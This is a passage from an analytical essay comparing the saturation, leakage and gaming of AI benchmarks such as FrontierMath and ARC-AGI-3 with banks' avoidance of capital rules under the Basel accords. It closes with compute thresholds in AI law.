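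How the developers adapted earlier determines which abilities are strong enough to produce this effect. Using the private weights to rescore the systems as they stood after 40 rounds gives the correct direction of change on all 13 benchmarks, but rescoring the starting systems gets three wrong. The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. In the rule-based runs, the gap for clinical and legal reasoning never widened when the opening set included a test of expert knowledge.

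Secrecy hardly changed what developers did. In the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the change in the gap came from rescoring the same abilities, so shifts in investment can explain little of it. When private questions had the same weights as public ones, no benchmark's gap moved consistently in either direction. The finding therefore depends on an assumption about how private and public tests differ, and Dave and colleagues didn't check whether any real benchmark fits it. New benchmarks also arrived in a preset order, so the developers adapted for 40 rounds without the evaluator revising any test in response.

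## The record of replaced AI benchmarks

Unlike the evaluator in that simulation, real benchmark owners change their tests in response to the models. They usually do so at saturation, when the best models' scores bunch together near the top of the scale. If the models have mastered the task, the benchmark was useful for as long as it was needed. But high scores can also mean that answers leaked into the training data, or that developers tailored their models to the test. Owners also replace questions that turn out to be faulty. With leaks, tailoring or faulty questions, the scores had stopped tracking the ability they were meant to measure, or had never tracked it well. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation in reasoning tests to both better models and probable leaks. Either cause leaves the owner needing new questions.

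| Benchmark | Best scores | What came next | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE (2019), which followed GLUE (2018) | Above human level within 18 months | BIG-bench | More varied tasks |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (November 2024) | Under 2% at launch, 50% by spring 2026 | Tier 4 | Research-level problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | About 5% at launch, 97.6% in September 2026 | Open Problems and Erdős | Problems nobody has solved |
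| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the set-up | In preparation | Perhaps open-ended innovation |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) takes the 18-month figure from the paper that introduced BIG-bench.

### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

FrontierMath is the best documented of these cases. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, built it with more than 60 mathematicians because older mathematics benchmarks could no longer separate the leading models. For Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers each turned several weeks of research into one problem with a checkable answer. Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades, as henry (2026) recalls in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's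 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The model's score of 97.6% corresponds to one miss in 41 private problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Leaked answers could therefore have raised OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what leaks would produce. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could see every problem but not every solution. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 later reached 90.2% on Tier 4.

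The last solution doesn't seem to have relied on shortcuts either. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Faulty questions had a much larger effect on the scores. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In 2026, after OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch had AI models screen the problems and mathematicians check the results. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones across all four tiers, together 42% of the total.

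Tier 4 accounted for 12 of the corrections and 7 of the deletions. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 problems in the old version, or 38%. If it failed all 19 faulty problems, it solved 62% of the 29 sound ones, and might have scored about that on the repaired test. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the repaired version. On these assumptions, about half of the 45-point rise between the two models came from fixing the test.

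Faulty questions can also be mistaken for a limit on what models can do. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch estimated that more attempts by the same models would raise the total to 70% at most. Since 42% of the problems later needed repair or removal, faulty questions probably accounted for part of that limit.

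### One model, two top scores

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar puzzles. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is the first with interactive games, in which the model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores in the table: 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves. With the model set to "low" reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Scores can therefore still rise substantially in the first setup but hardly at all in the second, and ARC Prize now publishes both.

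With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even after learning to win.

The stated goal of the series is to measure the gap between current AI and a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Replacing tests is part of the plan, because the owner needs a new one whenever models close the gap that the old one measured.

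### Leaks, tailoring and fresh questions

The record is less clean for SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a concern that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test. It also cites an analysis in which OpenAI found signs of leaked data in leading models and explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one version of the benchmark. As an example of more direct gaming, the paper quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Meta's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

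The usual check for leaked benchmark questions is to test the model on new ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score on a computer-security benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have memorized the old vulnerabilities from its training data, but the new questions may also be harder.

An older model can help separate these explanations if its training ended before either version came out. Suppose it scores 60% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, while a recent model falls from 90% to 60%. Roughly 10 points of the recent model's fall then come from harder questions, and the other 20 suggest leaks or tailoring. The split is approximate because harder questions may not lower every model's score by the same amount.

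New test data can also lower scores without changing how models rank. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes how Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the new ImageNet test, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. If the top models had ranked highest because of quirks in the old test, their scores should have dropped the most and other models should have overtaken them.

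Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when its scores are a poor measure of how good each one is. But the ImageNet result comes from new pictures of the same kind as the originals. The ranking can change if some developers train their models for the tested task much more than others do, or if the test answers were in a model's training data.

FrontierMath Erdős, a successor to Tier 4, consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Nobody knew the answers, so they could not leak at the start. Solutions will eventually enter training data. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes that Epoch could then drop every problem solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the test over time. A benchmark that adds new questions keeps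 its size, but its scores from different dates are harder to compare.

### Are benchmarks wearing out faster?

Saturation is common, though how common depends on the definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examines 60 language-model benchmarks and classes nearly half as saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Its saturation index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the margin of error. The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap grows.

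The margin of error depends on the number of questions, but the study replaces that number with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. A test with 1,000 questions is treated as if it had about 32. If the first model scores 90% on that test and the fifth scores 87%, the index is 0.87, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of questions, it would be 0.01, which counts as low. In the study's own check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when the real number was used, although their order from least to most saturated stayed much the same. The link with age is therefore better supported than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

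The study also finds that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate, so the link between age and saturation doesn't show that newer ones saturate faster. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* asserts that the chance of a benchmark lasting more than a year is shrinking fast. Tier 4 lasted 14 months and SuperGLUE 18, which fits that view, but SuperGLUE's time was measured to human-level performance and Tier 4's to a score near 100%. Models took at least as long to reach just 50% on the easier Tiers 1–3 as they took to get near 100% on Tier 4, partly because of faulty questions in Tiers 1–3. A fair test would compare many benchmarks from different years, using the same endpoint for all.

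### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

Many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks, and a developer may not have to cheat on all of them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else. This favours the developer, because in practice leaked data may help only partly and may make a model worse at other tasks.

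When a leaderboard ranks models by average score, the developer should start with the tasks where the model has the most to gain. If a benchmark has 50 tasks and the model averages 60% while the leader averages 70%, the model trails by 50 × 10 = 500 points in total. Training that raises the model's score on a task from 50% to 100% gains 50 points, so ten such tasks are enough to match the leader.

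A leaderboard can instead rank models by *mean win rate*, the average share of models that a model matches or beats on each task. A large gain in score then helps little if the model was already ahead of most rivals on that task. A third option, *pairwise majority*, puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on half or more of the tasks. Gordienko and colleagues applied these rules to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would have needed:

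| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The median model is far from first place, though, and developers with a realistic chance of winning have more reason to cheat. On MMLU, training on five or fewer subjects would have been enough to put 3 of the 22 models in first place by average score, including the existing leader. By mean win rate, it would have been enough only for that leader.

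A different weakness of mean win rate is that adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. Partly for this reason, HELM, a large evaluation project that began with mean win rate, switched to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. The switch probably made the leaderboard easier to rig, judging by Gordienko and colleagues' results.

### Who chooses the next benchmark

A developer can also gain by influencing which abilities the next benchmark covers. Suppose one model scores 80 in coding and 60 in law, while its rival scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, they tie at 70. If the benchmark's owner raises coding to 60% of the total, the first model wins 72 to 68, even though no answers have leaked and neither model has changed.

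In Esposito and Zhang's formal model, this incentive grows with the rewards for a high score and with how open the benchmark's designers are to influence. They argue that firms probably influence the choice of questions more often than the weights, and that a firm can also benefit from deciding when to retire a test. They don't measure how often any of this happens.

Branford and Kraft's main example is FrontierMath. They report that OpenAI and Epoch agreed not to disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark until OpenAI released its o3 model, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That conclusion is too strong for the scores themselves, given the results on withheld problems and from Anthropic's model. Funding may still have affected which abilities get attention. In September 2026,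 Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first on mathematics benchmarks but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so OpenAI looks better when the field focuses on mathematics. This doesn't show that OpenAI funded the benchmark for that reason. Popular benchmarks can also stay popular because everyone already uses them.

### Progress, treadmill or cycle

A series of replaced benchmarks, like the changes of measure in job training, could be progress, a cycle or drift. Drift here would mean that the tests keep getting harder without coming closer to the goal. The three-round limit for dynamic benchmarks doesn't settle which it is, because the limit assumes a fixed population of cases, and these successors introduced new kinds of task.

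Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that new reasoning tests can no longer have all four features of the classic ones, which used only text, took experts a few hours at most, had answers that were easy to grade, and covered things that experts could do better than AI. The article suggests, for example, entering AI work in contests and journals where people already judge one another. Such tests would be closer to real work, but slower and more expensive.

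Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of new questions to rise ever faster, because only a few experts can write questions at the limit of what AI can do. Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. Relative to what people earned in their main jobs, the hardest quarter of tasks paid about 28 percentage points more than the easiest quarter.

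In mathematics, a benchmark's owner doesn't need to know the answer to a problem if a computer can check the proof. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, has 68 problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked from about 650 unsolved ones in a public catalogue. Of those 68, 50 had already been written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Solving open problems is much closer to what mathematicians want from AI than producing a number that someone already knows. But requiring a proof in Lean adds a separate difficulty. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. In the first official run, with a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved 5. A low score can therefore reflect a small budget or the difficulty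 of writing in Lean, as well as weak mathematics.

There is little evidence of a cycle in which old weaknesses return. Epoch's article on classic benchmarks mentions a question from GSM8K, an old set of school mathematics problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. Such errors were becoming harder to find, and models had nearly reached the average human score on SimpleBench, which has similar trick questions. This looks more like a weakness that persisted than one that returned. FrontierMath Erdős could reveal a return, because if a later model fails a problem that an earlier one solved, Epoch plans to treat the failure as a possible sign of weaker mathematics.

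It is hard to tell whether replacing AI benchmarks leads to progress or only to more replacements, because models improve while the tests change and hardly anyone measures the goal separately. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to measure or did not define it. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

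Mathematics again offers some outside evidence. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution. Mathematicians may have become more willing to disclose it, which would explain part of the rise. But the rise came in the same months as the last climb in Tier 4 scores, and tailoring models to a benchmark would not by itself have made them useful to so many mathematicians.

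## Banks and their regulators

Governments have been rewriting the rules for banks for generations, whereas most benchmark owners have revised their tests only a few times. A bank lends mostly borrowed money, so regulators make it raise part of its funds from shareholders. This part, called the bank's *capital*, absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The main measure of this protection is the ratio of the bank's capital to the risks it takes. The economist Edward Kane spent decades describing how banks get around such measures and how regulators respond, which he called the *regulatory dialectic*.

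### Regulation, avoidance, re-regulation

Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, uses the steps of Hegel's dialectic to describe bank regulation. A new rule limits what banks can do, banks find ways around it, and regulators write another rule, which banks then try to get around. Kane distinguishes evasion, which breaks a rule, from avoidance, which follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Avoidance is like a child obeying only the letter of a parent's instructions. Parents can punish that as if it were disobedience, but a government bound by law usually can't punish avoidance.

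The regulation of American savings accounts followed the whole sequence. For decades, regulations capped the interest that banks could pay. When inflation pushed market rates above the caps in the 1970s, money-market funds, which were not banks, offered savers more, and Congress began phasing out the caps in 1980. The funds remained in business and needed emergency government support in 2008. Kane notes that by 2012 a former head of the agency that supervises national banks was publicly opposing further restrictions on the funds.

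Kane claims that this game "has no stationary equilibrium", so no set of rules and responses would last. Matching pennies has an equilibrium, but its players choose from a fixed list of moves, whereas banks keep inventing new products. Kane presents the model only in words and doesn't prove the claim.

According to Kane, banks avoid rules faster than regulators revise them. Regulators hesitate to close a loophole before they understand its effects, and their short terms in office make temporary fixes attractive. More than 18 months after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in response to the financial crisis, American agencies still had not settled many of the rules it required.

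Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, argued that when change is faster and less predictable, banks respond sooner and regulators later, which widens the gap between them. Suppose banks need 12 months to find a way around each new rule, and regulators need another 36 to close the loophole. The rules then work a quarter of the time. If faster change shortens the banks' time to 6 months and lengthens the regulators' to 48, the rules work a ninth of the time.

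Kane used this idea to explain how American banking changed in the 1960s and 1970s. But his explanation started from the hypothesis that regulators adapt more slowly than banks, so a good fit with events doesn't show how much slower they were. In formal models of strategic classification, the slower side can still do well if it plans for the other side's response, whereas Kane's regulators often wait for a crisis.

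### One measure, three accords

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, has agreed on three versions of the capital rules, which each country writes into its own law. All three rely on *risk-weighted assets*. A bank multiplies the amount of each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk, and adds up the results. Under the first accord, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of the total. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so €100 of lending required €8 of capital. Bonds from the government of a developed country generally had a weight of zero and required no capital.

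| Accord | How it treats risk | What a bank could do to need less capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basel I (1988) | Fixed weights for a few broad classes of assets | Sell safe loans and keep risky ones with the same weight |
| Basel II (2004) | Weights based on credit ratings or the bank's own models | Obtain flattering ratings or estimates |
| Basel III (2010, completed in 2017) | Higher minimums, limits on models and a leverage ratio | Delay recognizing losses, or move lending to firms outside the rules |

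Suppose a bank has lent €50 million to strong companies, on which it expects to lose 0.5% a year, and €50 million to weak companies, on which it expects to lose 3%. It sells the strong loans and buys bonds from a euro-area government in poor financial shape, with an expected loss of 1%:

| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Government bonds | Required capital | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
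| Before | €50m | €50m | – | €8m | €1.75m |
| After | – | €50m | €50m | €4m | €2m |

The required capital halves, even though expected losses rise by a seventh. If the bank keeps its €8 million of capital, it can report a ratio of 16% instead of 8% and will look much safer.

Kane reports that banks under pressure to hold more capital found it easy to improve their capital ratios by selling their least risky assets or by *securitizing* them (packaging loans into securities for investors). Kane also reports that EU officials set a risk weight of zero for the debt of every member state, including Greece.

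Basel II made the weights finer by basing them on credit ratings, but this gave banks a reason to influence the ratings. A top rating cut the weight on a company's bonds from 100% to 20%, so €100 million of them required €1.6 million of capital instead of €8 million. Kane argues that large banks persuaded rating agencies to overrate securitized loans. The accord also let countries give government debt in their own currency a lower weight than its rating implied. The EU used this exception to keep its zero weight, and Kane (2011) points out in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* that the EU's next proposal kept it too.

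Kane cites research by Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche as evidence that risk-weighted capital did not help predict which banks would need a rescue in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Most banks kept reporting capital far above the minimum during the crisis, which suggests to Kane that the minimum was not much of a burden. Avoidance may have inflated the reported ratios, as in the example, or the minimum may have been so low that banks had little need to avoid it. The first problem would require better weights, and the second a higher minimum.

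Basel III tried to address both and added two backstops. One is the *leverage ratio*, which requires capital worth at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk weights. In the example, this is about €3 million before and after the swap, so it isn't yet the stricter requirement. But if the bank also exchanged its weak loans for government bonds, its risk-weighted requirement would fall to zero, while the leverage ratio would still require €3 million. The other backstop limits how much banks can gain from using their own models. Once it applies in full, a bank whose model halves its risk-weighted assets can count a reduction of only 27.5%.

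The leverage ratio is hard to game by swapping assets because it treats them all alike. For the same reason, a bank constrained only by the leverage ratio could replace safe loans with riskier, higher-paying ones without needing more capital. The leverage ratio therefore works best alongside a risk-weighted capital ratio. A bank that is slow to recognize its losses overstates its capital, and therefore both ratios.

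### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States had still not finished adopting Basel III in early December 2026. A 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%. It failed because of opposition from Congress, the industry and some Federal Reserve governors, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A revised version in 2024 reduced the increase to 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

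The proposals of March 2026 would instead lower capital requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks and 7.8% for smaller ones, including changes to the Fed's stress tests, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. These percentages cover different groups of banks and different packages of rules, so they aren't strictly comparable. The Fed plans to vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). Kane counts both lobbying and avoidance as ways for banks to lighten their regulatory burden, and in this case opposition changed the rule before banks had to comply with it.

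The new proposals would also have the largest banks calculate their requirement by one method, instead of using two and applying the higher result. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) notes that this method doesn't use banks' own models for credit risk or operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or computer failures). Risk weights have therefore moved from standard categories to banks' own models and back toward standard categories, a reversal like the one in how American officials measured trainees' earnings. The return is only partial because the new categories are finer than the original ones and some models remain for trading risks.

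In its stress tests, the Fed estimates how much each bank would lose in an imagined recession. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will now invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and average the results over two years. This will let banks plan further ahead, but a bank that knows the model can also favour assets on which the model predicts small losses.

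The EU has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025 but has twice postponed the new rules on *market risk*, the risk of losses from trading. The European Commission worried that EU banks would be at a disadvantage while other major jurisdictions delayed. It had used up the postponements the law allowed, so in June 2026 it adopted a multiplier that cancels the increase in banks' capital requirements. For example, if the new rules raise a bank's requirement from €100 million to €125 million, the bank multiplies the new figure by 0.8.

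Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) explains that the multiplier was due to apply for three years from January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. During that time, a bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new measure would need only as much capital as under the old one.

### Why loopholes last and rules pile up

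A loophole becomes harder to close as more firms depend on it. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A network called CDARS splits large deposits among its members so that each part stays under the limit. Kane reports that this can give a single depositor as much as $50 million of coverage. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by 2012. Kane argues that use on this scale creates the equivalent of a "squatters right", because authorities are reluctant to undo a widespread practice.

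That reluctance is sometimes reasonable. Kane accepts that almost all forms of shadow banking (bank-like business outside the usual rules) benefit society in some way, since products that exploit government guarantees often also give customers a better or cheaper service. Money-market funds, for example, paid small savers interest that banks were not allowed to pay. Kane objects to CDARS because the network collects the fees while the public insurer bears the cost. A regulator could in principle correct that by charging for the extra coverage instead of banning the network.

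Regulators tend to add rules faster than they remove them. Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, call this *regulatory accretion* and find that American regulation grew over the preceding fifty years by almost any measure. They argue that compliance suffers as rules accumulate, even if every rule is clear and worth its cost, because the rules interact. The number of pairs that might conflict rises from 45 with ten rules to 190 with twenty. Their evidence includes a survey of environmental lawyers, which shows how the lawyers see the problem but doesn't measure how much non-compliance accretion causes.

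The accumulation of rules complicates Kane's account, because a firm that breaks a rule by mistake can look like one trying to get around it. A regulator who responds to either by adding another rule will make honest mistakes more common.

The EU's multiplier gives banks more to calculate, because it depends on their requirement under the old rules as well as the new ones. *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the old requirement follows the version of the law in force on 8 July 2024, so banks have to keep using a measure that the EU has replaced. The American plan to merge two calculations into one shows that regulators can also simplify.

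### A model of loopholes and supervision

In *A Model of Bank Credit Cycles*, Wei and Xu make what they consider a first attempt to formalize Kane's idea. Banks in their model choose between a safe project and a risky one that earns less on average but more when it succeeds. A bank's owners may prefer the risky project because depositors bear much of the loss if it fails. A supervisor limits how risky the project can be and gets better at this with practice. Depositors know this and let banks borrow more as supervision improves.

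The supervisor can control only the kinds of risky project it knows about. In each period, one bank can spend effort looking for a new kind. If it finds one, the other banks copy it and many of them fail. Depositors then lose confidence, and the supervisor has to start learning about the new kind of project.

The table applies Wei and Xu's formulas to one set of illustrative values. The safe project succeeds 98% of the time and earns 5% on average. The risky project loses 5.5% on average and succeeds half the time when unsupervised. Depositors could earn 2% elsewhere, and searching for loopholes is expensive. Output is measured per unit of the bank's own money, after subtracting what the funds could have earned elsewhere.

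| Lowest chance of success the supervisor allows | Assets per unit of own money | Chance of a crisis | Output in a normal period | Output in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.5% | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 3.5% | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| 85% | 4.1 | 5.7% | 0.12 | −0.31 |

As supervision improves, banks borrow more, which raises both the reward for finding a loophole and the damage when they find one. A longer boom therefore makes a crisis more likely and more severe. Output grows gradually and collapses suddenly, because the supervisor learns slowly but a new loophole makes much of its expertise useless at once. Wei and Xu quote a 2010 remark by Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra: "The more effective regulation is, the greater the incentive to find ways around it".

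Better supervision is still worthwhile in this example, because average output, including crises, rises from 0.04 in the first row to 0.10 in the last. Each round of regulation can therefore leave society better off even if the rounds never end and the crises get worse.

The model also qualifies Kane's claim that there is no stationary equilibrium. Supervision and borrowing keep rising and collapsing, but the share of time the economy spends in each row settles in the long run. Every crisis comes at an unpredictable time and from a new loophole, whereas old strategies return in the recurrent play of zero-sum games.

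Wei and Xu also consider a cap on borrowing, similar to a leverage ratio. With a cap of 2.2 units of assets per unit of its own money, the bank in the last row would search for loopholes only as hard as the one in the third row. The chance of a crisis would stay at 3.5%, and the loss in a crisis would be 0.17 instead of 0.31. But output in normal periods would be lower, and average output would fall from 0.10 to 0.06, so the cap wouldn't be worthwhile here. Wei and Xu find that a cap is worthwhile under certain conditions, because good times last longer when there are fewer crises.

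The model's predictions fit some of the historical evidence. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 14 developed countries over 140 years and found that a long period of credit growth was the best single predictor of a financial crisis. Other theories of credit booms also predict this, so this finding doesn't show that loopholes cause the crises. The model also assumes that there is always another loophole, which is close to assuming Kane's conclusion.

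### Thresholds that progress leaves behind

Inflation can make a measure stop working even if nobody avoids it. Many American bank rules apply only to banks above a fixed size in dollars. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in December 2026 that some of these cutoffs had not changed in four decades, EconoTimes reports. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $100 million cutoff must rise to $326 million over 40 years to keep the same real value. If it stays fixed, the rule gradually covers banks too small to need it. The Fed is preparing a proposal to adjust its cutoffs every five years.

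AI laws have a similar problem in the opposite direction. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Both laws use computation as a proxy for what a model can do. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later. Increasingly capable models would then fall below any fixed threshold.

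Computation is expensive and developers have reason to save it anyway, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Signs of deliberate avoidance would include a cluster of models just under the threshold, or a developer splitting one large training run into several smaller ones for no technical reason. A regulator can fix an outdated threshold by updating the number on a schedule, but if developers are deliberately staying below it, a lower number may only move the cluster. The regulator would then have to change what counts towards the threshold, or test the models' abilities directly and accept that developers may tailor their models to the tests.
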